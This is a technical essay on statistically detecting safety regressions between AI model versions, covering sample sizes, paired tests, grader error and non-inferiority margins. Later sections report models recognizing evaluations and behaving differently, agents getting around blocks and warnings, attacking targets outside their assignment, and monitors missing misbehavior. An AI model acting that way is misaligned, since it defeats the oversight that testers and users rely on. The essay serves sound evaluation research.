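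A test can require far fewer prompts if the prompts are difficult. If the old version fails on 20% of a hard set and an update doubles its failures, about 80 prompts are enough to detect the increase. But hard prompts help only if the update multiplies the failure rate. If it adds one percentage point on every set, detecting the rise from 20% to 21% on the hard set takes more than 25,000 prompts, ten times as many as detecting a rise from 1% to 2% on an easier set.

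### When no test fails

Many safety tests end without a single failure. If the true compliance rate is *p*, the chance of *n* refusals in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest rate that would still produce *n* straight refusals at least 5% of the time satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, that rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If a model refuses all 1,000 prompts in a test, the 95% upper limit on its compliance rate is 0.3%. With 53 prompts, the limit is 5.5%. So even if both versions refuse all 1,000 prompts, the new one could still comply with three requests in a thousand where the old one complies with none. A tester needs 300,000 refusals and no failures to lower the limit to 1 in 100,000. A single failure in *n* prompts raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

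In this rule, *n* is the number of independent prompts. A thousand refusals of the same ten prompts support a low limit on the compliance rate for those ten, but they provide very little evidence about any others.

### Giving both versions the same prompts

The basic formula assumes that the two versions answer different prompts. A regression suite gives them the same prompts, so a tester can compare the two answers to each one. Suppose the old version complied with 20 of 1,000 prompts and the new version with 28. Both versions complied with 16 of the prompts, only the new version complied with another 12, and only the old version complied with another 4. If the tester treats the two rates as independent, the *p*-value is 0.24, so an unchanged model would produce a difference at least this large about a quarter of the time.

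McNemar's test uses only the 16 prompts on which the versions disagree. If the update had no effect on the compliance rate, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 in 16 tosses is 0.077. This is still above the usual threshold of 0.05, but it is much stronger evidence than the unpaired comparison provided.

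*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends the exact one-sided form of the test, which gives 0.038 in this example. The researchers developed the method at Amazon to check whether cheaper ways of running a model make its answers worse. In one case, storing a model's working memory at lower precision reduced its accuracy by 0.79 points over 25,282 exam questions. Earlier researchers had treated even a two-point drop as negligible, but the paired test showed that a result this lopsided would have a probability of about 1 in 60,000 if the model had not changed.

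How much pairing saves depends on how far the two versions' failures overlap. If *f* is the share of prompts on which the versions disagree and *d* is the rise in the compliance rate, the required number of prompts is about 7.85 (*f* − *d*²)/*d*². For a rise from 1% to 2%, there are three instructive cases:

- The versions fail on unrelated prompts, so *f* is almost 3%. The tester still needs 2,300 prompts, and pairing saves nothing.
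- The new version newly complies with 1.5% of prompts and newly refuses 0.5%, so *f* is 2%. The requirement falls to about 1,560.
- The new version fails wherever the old one did and on another 1% of prompts. The requirement falls to about 780.

Pairing requires no extra testing when the answers already exist, but the tester has to keep the result for every prompt. A reader of a system card usually sees only the two rates, so they can only make the weaker, unpaired comparison.

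### Comparing the old version with itself

When Kübler and colleagues reran an unchanged model at temperature zero, the scores on about 330 questions (1.3%) flipped. Changing the hardware or serving software raised this to between 2.4% and 2.8%. The flips went about equally in both directions, so accuracy moved by only 0.02 points in the rerun without hardware or software changes.

Refusals vary more. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, running each prompt five times at each of four temperatures. A grader classed each response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Across the five runs, 5% to 12% of the prompts received more than one verdict at temperature zero, and 13% to 24% did at temperature one. Some of this variation came from the grader. The instability was concentrated in requests where the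 right answer is debatable. For one model, nearly 90% of copyright prompts were unstable, while none of the 15 self-harm prompts were.

Running the old version twice shows how many negative flips to expect by chance. In the example above, suppose the second run newly complies with five prompts and newly refuses five others. Then roughly five of the new version's 12 negative flips would have happened without an update. McNemar's test allows for this when it compares the overall rates, since random flips go both ways. But a list of negative flips includes the random ones, so an engineer who investigates all 12 will spend part of the time on changes that the update didn't cause.

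Comparing a model with itself also tests the measurement. Kaplan asked each of 40 model configurations the same questions twice. On questions about whether a model would seek extra resources for itself, the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in two cases, the number expected by chance. But readings of one unmodified model varied by up to about three points across server instances. A tester who runs the old version on one server and the new version on another could mistake that variation for a regression. Rerunning the old version alongside the new one in each session reveals the problem.

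### Several answers to each prompt

Repeated sampling reduces the randomness in each prompt's result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates this randomness from the variation between prompts. Let σ² be the average variance of a single answer around its prompt's elicitation probability, for each version. Let ω² be the variance, across prompts, of the change in elicitation probability from the old version to the new. With *K* answers per prompt from each version, the required number of prompts is

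*n* = (*z*α + *z*β)² (ω² + σ²(old)/*K* + σ²(new)/*K*) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

Only the σ² terms shrink as *K* grows, so the benefit of repeating prompts depends on how a rise in compliance from 1% to 2% is spread across them. At one extreme, every prompt has a 1% chance of eliciting compliance before the update and a 2% chance after it. Because the prompts are interchangeable, ω² is zero, and ten answers to each of 232 prompts are as informative as one answer to each of 2,315. At the other extreme, the old version always complies with 1% of the prompts and always refuses the rest, while the new version always complies with those and another 1%. Then σ² is zero, and the tester needs about 780 prompts whether each is asked once or ten times.

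Real suites fall between these extremes. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models on mathematics and programming questions and found that the randomness of individual answers usually contributed more noise than the variation between questions. On a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest significant difference fell from 11 points to 8 with pairing, and to between 2 and 4 with both pairing and averaging. Refusal tests may gain less if the model refuses most prompts every time. Running the old version several times on a few hundred prompts would give estimates for the formula.

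Wang also distinguishes between asking whether the model got worse on these particular prompts and asking whether it got worse on the wider population of requests they represent. Variation between prompts doesn't matter for the first question. If each version in the earlier example always gives the same answer to a given prompt, the new version complies with 28 of the 1,000 prompts and the old one with 20, and no significance test is needed. The *p*-value of 0.077 concerns the second question. The first question may be the right one for a prompt that reproduces a past incident, but not for a claim about how users will fare.

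Repeated answers are also the only way to detect a change in how often a model complies with a prompt it usually refuses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that many prompts have elicitation probabilities above zero but below 1%, and used them to forecast failures at a larger scale. If an update raises such a probability from 0.1% to 5%, a single answer will still be a refusal 95% of the time. The number of repetitions needed depends on the temperature. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that one answer was enough at temperature zero. At temperature one, a single answer disagreed with the prompt's majority verdict in almost 10% of cases, and even three answers left about 5% wrong.

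Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce this noise unless the model will be used at the lower temperature. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely next word. Suppose a prompt draws compliance 30% of the time in normal use, and a single word decides whether the model complies. At temperature zero the model would refuse every time, so an update that raised the probability of compliance to 45% would leave the score unchanged.

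Another way to save money is to leave out prompts whose results never change. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times on 12,032 exam questions and found 5,604 whose score was the same in every run. Removing these nearly halved the set and kept between 86% and 89% of the flips that two compressed copies of the model later produced. This works for compression, which changes a model only slightly, but retraining can change answers that were previously stable. A new failure would be most worrying on a request that the old version refused ten times out of ten, so safety testers should keep those prompts, even if they run some of them less often.

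### Related prompts and small suites

Test writers often produce several versions of each prompt, for instance by rewording it or adding a jailbreak. The model's answers to these variants tend to agree, so each additional variant provides less information than a new request. If the answers to *m* variants of each request have a correlation of ρ, the variance is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent prompts. Kaplan used six paraphrases per question and found that correlation raised the variance of a comparison by a factor of up to three, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.4. In the worst case, 180 prompts provided only as much information as 60 independent ones. A suite built in the same way would need up to 6,900 prompts to distinguish a compliance rate of 1% from one of 2%.

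The error can be larger when many items share a source. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one, so the questions carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. A tester can avoid this mistake by treating each original request as the unit and calculating the standard error from the variation between requests. Kaplan applies the same reasoning to a widely cited experiment in which Betley and colleagues measured misalignment with eight questions. Collecting more replies to those questions does not increase the number of independent questions.

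Small suites also need different confidence intervals. The textbook interval, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), relies on the central limit theorem, which describes averages of many independent results. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that these intervals are usually too narrow with fewer than a few hundred items. In its simulations with 100 items, averaged over all possible success rates, 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. Success rates on safety tests are usually close to 0% or 100%, where the formula works worst. If the true compliance rate is 1%, 37% of runs with 100 prompts produce no compliant responses. The formula then gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which excludes the true rate.

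Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, both of which give sensible results when there are no failures. For no failures in 100 prompts, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 3.7%. Its upper limit is slightly above the 3% given by the rule of three because only half of the interval's 5% error applies to the upper end. For one failure in 100, the textbook interval runs from −0.9% to 3.0% and the Wilson interval from 0.2% to 5.4%.

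Bowyer and colleagues found similar problems with the bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by resampling the test results thousands of times. Kaplan used the bootstrap with only 30 questions, so these results give some reason to doubt Kaplan's intervals. However, the intervals excluded zero in only two of 40 comparisons of a model with itself, which suggests that they were not much too narrow. For clustered data in small samples, Bowyer and colleagues found that only a Bayesian model of the clusters gave intervals with the right coverage.

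### Random mistakes by the grader

So far the grader has been perfect. A real one has a sensitivity, the share of harmful answers that it flags, and a false positive rate, the share of safe answers that it flags by mistake. With a sensitivity of *s* and a false positive rate of *e*, a true compliance rate of *p* produces an expected observed rate of

*q* = *sp* + *e*(1 − *p*).

At 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate, true rates of 1% and 2% appear as 1.89% and 2.78%. The gap narrows from 1 percentage point to 0.89, and false alarms make up more than half of the failures recorded for the old version. Using the observed rates in the sample-size formula raises the number of prompts needed per version from 2,300 to 4,500.

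| Sensitivity | False positive rate | Prompts per version to tell 1% from 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 2,300 |
| 90% | 0% | 2,600 |
| 90% | 1% | 4,500 |
| 90% | 5% | 12,800 |

When compliance rates are low, a grader that wrongly flags one safe answer in twenty greatly increases the number of tests needed, because nearly all the answers are safe, while missing one harmful answer in ten increases it only slightly. It is therefore more useful to have a person review the flagged answers than to look for the few harmful ones the grader missed.

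Kaplan reached a different conclusion about graders, attributing only 2% to 16% of the variability in each comparison to the grader and advising testers to add more questions before improving the grader. This is consistent with the table, because Kaplan's models gave undesirable answers far more often than 1% of the time, so false positives mattered less. Kaplan also estimated the grader's share by scoring the same replies twice, which detects inconsistency but not mistakes the grader makes both times.

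Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests. In terms of compliance, it is

*p* = (*q* − *e*) / (*s* − *e*).

This turns 1.89% back into 1%. It multiplies the difference and its standard error by the same factor, so the test still requires as many prompts. It also adds uncertainty, because the tester has to estimate *s* and *e* by comparing the grader's labels with human ones. If 200 safe answers yield a false positive rate of 1%, the standard error of that estimate is 0.7 percentage points, almost as large as the compliance rate being measured.

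The difficulty is smaller when comparing versions. The difference between the corrected rates is (*q*₂ − *q*₁)/(*s* − *e*), so the uncertain *e* appears only in the denominator. This formula assumes that the grader has the same error rates for both versions, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that testers need evidence for that assumption.

### Many categories

Testing each category of a suite separately makes false alarms more likely. With 40 independent tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. About half of false alarms are apparent improvements, but the probability of at least one false regression is still 64%. A developer who investigates every significant drop will have something to investigate after most releases even if nothing has changed, and may learn to dismiss the results.

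The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 40 categories, each test must be significant at the 0.125% level, which raises *z*α from 1.96 to 3.23. If the tester keeps 2,300 prompts per category, the power to detect a rise from 1% to 2% falls from 80% to 34%. Restoring 80% power takes about 4,900 prompts per category and version, or 195,000 per version across the whole suite. The correction protects the developer from false alarms, but unless the suite grows, more regressions go undetected and affect users.

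Combining the categories into one test is cheaper, but it can hide the regression the tester is looking for. In a preliminary run, Kaplan found clear shifts in two of seven dimensions of behavior while the overall score did not move. Kübler and colleagues suggest running three combined tests:

- The pooled test adds up the flips from all categories and works best when the whole model has become slightly worse.
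- The max drop test takes the most significant decline in any category and simulates how large the largest decline would be by chance. It works best when only one category has changed.
- Fisher's method adds up the logarithms of the individual *p*-values and is a compromise between the other two.

If a tester raises an alarm whenever any of the three results is significant at level α, the chance of a false alarm is at most 3α.

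Testers can also screen all 40 categories at the 5% level, then use fresh prompts to retest any that appear worse. An unchanged model will show about one false regression in the first round, which the second round will usually rule out. Real regressions are harder to confirm this way because both rounds must detect them. If each round has 80% power, both will detect a real regression 64% of the time, so the second round should be larger than the first. Software such as *evalci* (2026), a library for comparing models, automates corrections for multiple tests along with paired and clustered analysis, all using methods that are decades old.

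### "No significant difference" and non-inferiority

A significance test assumes that nothing has changed unless the data provide enough evidence otherwise. A small suite will rarely provide that evidence, so a developer could pass the test by running fewer prompts. A result of "no significant difference" may mean that the versions are equally safe or that the suite was too small to show a difference.

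A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The tester first sets a non-inferiority margin Δ, the largest tolerable rise in the compliance rate. The starting assumption is that the rate has risen by at least Δ, and the new version passes only if the data rule this out, which means the upper confidence limit for the rise must be below Δ.

If each version complies with 5 of 500 prompts, no significance test would find a difference. But the upper 95% limit for the rise is about one percentage point, so the new version fails a non-inferiority test with a margin of half a point. If the true rates are both 1%, the tester needs about 4,900 prompts per version for an 80% chance of passing with that margin, and about 122,000 with a margin of a tenth of a point. The tester has to choose the margin before seeing the interval, because afterward they can always find one that the new version satisfies.

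If a new version must pass a non-inferiority test in every category, no correction for multiple tests is necessary. A version that is unacceptably worse on, say, biological weapons still has at most a 5% chance of passing in that category, however many others there are. But each added category makes a harmless update more likely to fail. With 80% power in each of 40 independent categories, a version that is no worse anywhere would almost never pass them all. For an 80% chance of passing the whole suite, each category needs 99.4% power, which takes about 13,900 prompts per version. Developers can reduce the number of prompts by using narrow margins only for the gravest harms.

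*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same burden of proof to a fixed ceiling on the failure rate, using an automated grader. The method estimates the grader's error rates from a small set of human labels and makes the pass mark stricter to allow for the uncertainty in those estimates. The allowance can be large. For example, the ceiling might be 2%, with 10,000 answers labeled by the earlier grader, which has 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate. With human labels for 20 harmful and 100 safe answers, a model would need a true failure rate of about 0.16% or lower to have an even chance of passing under the paper's formula. With human labels for 1,000 safe answers instead of 100, a model with a true rate of 1.3% would have the same chance.

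A passed test covers only the configuration the tester used. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that can reason before it answers, on 6,000 medical answers, three-quarters of them subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model and a copy trained only on correct answers differed by no more than three points in their tendency to seek extra resources, a margin many testers would accept. With reasoning off, the same model gave the desired answer 30 points less often than the copy. If customers can turn reasoning off, the developer has to run the non-inferiority test in both settings.

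### Small losses over several releases

Suppose the compliance rate rises by 0.3 points with every release, from 1.0% to 2.5% after five, and each version is tested on 1,000 prompts. In an unpaired comparison of the first two versions, a difference is significant only if it exceeds about 0.9 points, three times the real rise. The test has a 9% chance of detecting that rise. The chance drops to 6% for later releases because the results vary more as the rate goes up. Detecting the first rise with 80% power would take almost 20,000 prompts per version.

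If compliance rises steadily from 1.0% in the first version to 2.5% in the sixth, comparing those two versions requires only about 1,200 prompts per version for 80% power. With 1,000 prompts per version, the comparison would detect the rise 73% of the time. A trend test across all six versions, which also uses the intermediate results, would detect it about 86% of the time. This test is less suitable when the rate jumps once and then stays level.

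Non-inferiority margins can also let losses accumulate. With a margin of half a point per release, compliance can rise 2.5 points over five releases even though every version passes against its predecessor. To prevent this, the developer can set a second margin against the anchor, for example one point in total, or use a fixed ceiling like Feng and colleagues'. Either limit works only if it stays fixed. If the developer makes each new release the anchor, the test again compares each version only with its predecessor.

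Choosing the anchor by its past score introduces a bias. If six versions all have a true compliance rate of 2% and each is tested on 1,000 prompts, the best will show a rate of about 1.4% by luck, and an equally safe successor will look worse. Retesting the anchor alongside the new version, with fresh samples and the same grader, removes the bias.

Comparing each version with both its predecessor and the anchor adds one test per category. With a Bonferroni correction for two tests, the tester needs about 21% more prompts to keep the same power.

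## Whether scores from two versions mean the same thing

A change in score shows that a model's disposition has changed only if the test measures the same disposition in both versions and the change is larger than chance would explain. Significance tests and larger samples only deal with chance. If the test measures something different in the new version, adding prompts just narrows the confidence interval around a misleading number. Psychologists have the same problem when they compare questionnaire scores between countries, and they use the term "measurement invariance" to mean that a test measures the same thing in each group.

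### Versions that recognize the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Evaluators mostly measure it by reading the model's written reasoning. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, reports that the speaker first saw spontaneous cases in Claude Sonnet 3.7, which remarked in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases that a scenario could be a test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, called out its evaluators or refused to continue about 13% of the time.

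The rates have since risen much further. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found voiced awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples and 27.7% of GPT-5.5's at the same reasoning effort. At the highest effort, GPT-6 Astra's rate was 50.6%. By Mowshowitz's summary, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, while most alignment scores stayed similar. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time, and so takes similar scores as a sign of decline.

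Models can develop awareness even when developers don't train for it. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a joint post from Apollo and OpenAI, reports that reasoning of this kind increased during reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities. An update meant only to improve a model's programming ability can therefore change what its safety tests measure.

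Some arithmetic shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose a version recognizes the test in a share *a* of runs, misbehaves at a rate *v* in those runs, and misbehaves at a rate *u* in the others. The test measures

*av* + (1 − *a*)*u*,

whereas users mostly experience *u*. Take Apollo's two awareness rates, and suppose that both versions misbehave 5% of the time when they don't recognize the test and never when they do. The older version scores 3.6% and the newer one 2.9%, an apparent improvement of almost a fifth from awareness alone. If the newer version's *u* had risen to 6%, it would score 3.5%, and the test would still show a slight improvement.

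Anthropic looked for this effect in Sonnet 4.5. Transformer reports that when Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of fake or suspicious content, it voiced awareness of being tested much less often and, in some cases, misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness explained only part of the improvement. Anthropic also suggested, as quoted in Tangermann's *Anthropic Safety Researchers Run Into Trouble*, that earlier versions had recognized the tests as fiction and "played along", which would make them look worse than they were. At OpenAI, training against covert actions cut their rate in the o3 model from 13% to 0.4%, but the company said that a better ability to recognize tests may have confounded the result.

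Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. In its December 2026 post on measuring alignment, OpenAI describes a study of models that often reason about how they will be graded, rewarded or monitored (metagaming). These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI gives no rates, but says that what a model thinks the test is measuring can help explain the gap. A model that thinks an access-denied error is part of a puzzle may look for a way around it. If the failure rate is 60% when the model is aware of the test (*v*) and 10% when it is not (*u*), a rise in awareness from 20% to 40% raises the overall failure rate from 20% to 30%, and the tester sees a regression that users would not.

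Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so OpenAI concluded that the tests remained useful for comparing models. One of its tests in this area, Respecting Warnings, begins just after an agent meets a barrier. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%, both at maximum reasoning effort. The December finding gives some support for ranking Astra ahead of Sol, but none for using either percentage to estimate how often this happens in real use.

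The UK government's AI Security Institute had a similar difficulty with Astra. In simulated security challenges, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes identified real flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly recognizes a simulation, the results are much weaker evidence about real settings. But the institute pointed to security incidents in which other companies' models wrongly called parts of their environment simulated before overstepping their limits. A tester therefore can't dismiss a failure just because the model said it was in a test.

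The quickest check is to repeat the comparison without the runs in which either version voiced awareness of being tested. OpenAI did this for a set of internal coding tasks, and Astra's reduction in severe misbehavior relative to GPT-5.6 Sol changed little, from 53% to about 57%. The check misses awareness that a model doesn't voice, and it may miss more of it in one version than in the other. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that a model that reasons in fewer words may voice less awareness than it has.

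A second check is to make the tests more realistic and run both versions again. Anthropic rewrote scenarios for Petri, its automated auditing tool, and added a classifier that judges how realistic each one is. Both measures lowered awareness of being tested across ten models. Testers need to repeat this work because a newer model may recognize a scenario as a test when its predecessor did not. Testers can also replay real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that this produces awareness rates close to those in real use.

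### Graders that err more on one version

The corrections for grader error in the previous section assume that the grader makes mistakes equally often on both versions. Suppose both versions comply with 1% of harmful requests and the grader catches 90% of harmful answers, but it wrongly flags 1% of the old version's safe answers and 2% of the new version's. The observed rates are 1.89% and 2.88%. If the grader instead wrongly flagged 1% of safe answers from both versions, a real doubling of the compliance rate would produce 1.89% and 2.78%. The tester can't distinguish these two cases from the scores alone.

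Differences in answer length can make scores from two versions misleading to compare. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that HealthBench, a test of medical answers, can reward longer responses because they have more chances to meet the grading criteria. GPT-5.1 scored 64.2 with answers averaging 4,222 characters, and GPT-5.2 scored 60.7 with answers averaging 2,645, which looks like a regression of 3.5 points. OpenAI estimated the effect of length by running several models at different levels of verbosity, and now deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. With this adjustment, GPT-5.1 scores 50.9 and GPT-5.2 scores 56.8, an improvement of 5.9 points.

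Corrections can also affect two versions unequally. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) compared archived copies of the launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra. Within hours, the reported hallucination rate fell from 4.2% to 2% for Astra and from 12.2% to 9.4% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rate went from about a third of Sol's to about a fifth. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that users could make meaningful comparisons.

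The GPT-5.5 card reports that GPT-5.5 appeared to fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4 on ordinary ChatGPT prompts. OpenAI suspected that its process for removing personal details from conversations was causing false positives, perhaps at different rates for the two models, and promised to investigate. Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, found this explanation possible but replied that a developer without time to investigate a flaw in its test has to assume the worst case until it does.

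That is a sound rule for deciding on a release, because the developer has an interest in the favorable explanation and can easily find a suspected cause after a bad result. But as an estimate of what happened, the worst case is no better supported than the suspicion. Investigating only bad results is also risky, because it removes false regressions from the record but leaves false improvements in it.

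The most direct check is blind human review. The tester mixes the flagged answers from both versions, removes anything that identifies the model, and asks people to judge whether each answer is harmful. In the invented example, with 10,000 answers from each version, the reviewers would read 189 flagged answers from the old version and 288 from the new one. They would find 90 harmful answers in each group, so the apparent regression would disappear.

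Reviewing flagged answers can't reveal harm that the grader missed. If the true compliance rate doubles from 1% to 2% while the grader's sensitivity falls from 90% to 45%, reviewers will find 90 harmful answers per 10,000 from both versions. Such a fall is most likely when a new version misbehaves in an unfamiliar way. OpenAI tested this with the monitor it uses on its own coding agents by removing a category of misbehavior from the monitor's instructions and grading known cases again. The monitor still gave 95% of the severe cases at least the second-highest severity level that occurs in practice. However, it gave fewer than half of them their proper level, and staff mainly review cases rated at that proper level or above.

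The internal comparison of Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol has this weakness because OpenAI's monitor judged misbehavior from the models' written reasoning. The same system card reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information, so some of the 53% reduction could come from the monitor missing more misbehavior. A researcher could test this by planting known misbehavior, written in each model's usual style, in transcripts from both models and counting how much of it the monitor finds.

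### Scores near the ceiling

eWeek reported that when OpenAI launched a public page of safety results in May 2025, most of its models scored about 0.99 on refusing harmful prompts. When scores are this close to the maximum, two versions can both pass easily even if one has become weaker, because detecting a doubling of rare failures takes so many prompts.

The highest achievable score may also be well below 100%, because graders disagree and some criteria are debatable. OpenAI believes its best models are approaching such a limit on HealthBench, though their adjusted scores are still below 60. Scores on an easier variant, HealthBench Consensus, barely changed from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, with every main model scoring between 94.4 and 96.3. Over the same period, scores on HealthBench Professional, a test of answers for clinicians, rose from 46.2 to 64.7.

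Saturated tests have still revealed losses. GPT-5.4 resisted 99.8% of attacks in an OpenAI test of prompt injection, a score Mowshowitz considered too high for a realistic test, yet GPT-5.5 resisted only 96.3%. On OpenAI's extremism prompts, three successive reasoning models scored 100% before GPT-5.5 scored 92.5%, or four failures in 53 conversations. Compared with GPT-5.4 alone, this is weak evidence of a regression. But if all four versions were equally likely to fail, the chance that all four failures would come from the newest one is (1/4)⁴, or 0.4%. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because this category was picked from nine for its striking result, but a long record of perfect scores does make a later drop stronger evidence.

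Testers can bring scores below the ceiling by using harder variants of the same requests, or by letting an attacker adapt and try again. Gray Swan estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attacks would succeed at 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra. The harder variants have to be difficult for both versions, so testers can't just collect them from the old version's failures.

### Tests that leak or become targets

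A test leaks when its prompts, or close copies of them, enter the training data. The new version may then have learned the answers without changing how it handles similar requests. A developer can also optimize against a test without training on it, by testing several candidate models and releasing the one with the best score. That score will partly reflect luck, as it does when a tester chooses an anchor version by its past score.

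The usual check is a held-out variant, which keeps the situation but changes the details. Both versions have to answer it, because the variant may be harder than the original prompt. Suppose the new version fails on 3% of the familiar prompts and 10% of the variants. If the old version failed on 10% and 11%, probably only about one point of the seven-point drop on familiar prompts is real improvement, and the other six come from familiarity. If the old version failed on 10% and 33%, the variants are harder for both versions, and the improvement is real.

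Building a test after training has ended rules out direct leakage. OpenAI did this with Respecting Warnings and with a test in which a second model has just blocked an agent's command as unsafe. In the second test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, and Astra did so in none. Once a developer has used such a test, however, its results can influence the training of the next version, so the test may be independent for only one release.

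A test can pass this check and fail the check for awareness. OpenAI planted a honeypot, a tempting target outside the assigned task, in very difficult hacking exercises. It designed the test after a security incident involving earlier models at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and says it did not build matching training exercises. Sol attacked the honeypot in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that the setup is contrived and that Astra reasoned about its grading in at least half of the runs. According to OpenAI, most of that reasoning was about whether the task was intentionally impossible, while Sol also reasoned about how the honeypot was constructed. A model has a clear reason to avoid the honeypot only if it knows which behavior is being tested, and it can know that a task is a test without knowing this. OpenAI suggests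 that tests with metagaming, in which a model reasons about how it is graded, can be treated like tests the model saw in training.

Training against a test does not harm the comparison if the improvement carries over to real use. While working on a model for long tasks, OpenAI built tests from real incidents and found that improving the model's performance on them led to safer behavior after deployment.

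### Labels from an older policy

If evaluators use labels written before a policy change, they will count some answers as failures even though the new policy allows them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes one such change, from judging requests to judging answers. Evaluators can check for this problem by saving the old version's answers, grading them again under the new rules, and comparing both versions' compliance rates under each set of rules.

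| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 3% | 1% |
| New version | 12% | 2% |

A developer who scores each version under the policy in force at the time will report that compliance improved from 3% to 2%. But the new version is worse when both versions are scored under the same policy, whether old or new. Under the old policy, compliance rose from 3% to 12%, mostly because of answers that the new policy permits. Under the new policy, it doubled from 1% to 2%, which is a regression. Publishing all four numbers lets readers who disagree with the new policy make their own comparison, and makes it harder to hide a regression by loosening the policy.

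Some prompts no longer test for violations of the current rules. GPT-5.5 scored 86.8% on hate, down from GPT-5.4's 94.3%, and OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate hateful text, which do not violate its policy. OpenAI kept the original score in the table and added a note. A fuller correction would remove the translation requests and recalculate the scores for every model listed, since earlier models may have lost points on the same requests.

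Regrading saved answers works only if the inputs are still suitable. When a policy change also alters the system prompt or the model's tools, the saved answers come from conditions that no longer exist, so the tester has to run the old version again.

### When the checks disagree

Suppose a developer has set a non-inferiority margin of 0.5 percentage points. On familiar prompts, compliance rises by 1.0 points according to the automated grader and 0.2 points according to blind reviewers. On held-out variants, it rises by 0.7 points according to the same automated grader. These figures should not be averaged, because the reviewers corrected for grading mistakes and the variants corrected for familiarity. The next step is to have the reviewers label the answers to the variants. If they also find a rise of 0.7 points, the familiar prompts hid a regression. If they find 0.2 points, the automated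 grader's mistakes probably caused the larger figures, and the new version passes if the upper confidence limit is also below the margin.

Disagreement between tests and real use is harder to resolve, partly because failure rates from real use are available only after release and also reflect changes in traffic and in the product's filters. When these rates are reliable, they measure how often ordinary users encounter a failure better than tests do. But they provide little evidence about situations that ordinary users seldom create, so a lower score on a test of such situations remains valid even if the failure rates from real use have not changed.

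It takes several past releases to check whether a test tends to rank versions correctly. With only three versions, a worthless test will match the order seen in real use by chance one time in six. Even a test that always ranks versions correctly may misstate the size of the difference between them. A developer can use such a test to choose between two candidates, but not to establish that a rise in compliance is smaller than half a point.

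If the disagreement remains, an unexplained worse result should count against the release until someone has identified the cause and corrected for it in both versions. An unexplained better result supports only the claim that the new version did better on the evaluations. *GPT-6 Astra*, a critical review of the system card, accepts only that claim about the model, while OpenAI's summary of its results calls GPT-6 Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol.

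## Behavior triggered only by rare inputs

Even a valid, well-graded test covers only the kinds of input that its prompts contain. Developers tend to call the failures it misses "rare", but the term covers two different problems. Suppose two updates each add one harmful answer per 100,000 requests. The first gives every request a 1 in 100,000 chance of drawing a harmful answer, so a tester can find the failure by repeating almost any harmful prompt often enough. The second leaves almost all requests as safe as before, but makes the model comply every time with one kind of request that accounts for 1 in 100,000. That kind of request is a rare trigger, an input that seldom occurs in use but often produces the unwanted behavior when it does. Repeating ordinary prompts will not reveal it, though a single attempt with the right prompt usually will.

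### Improbable answers and consistent failures

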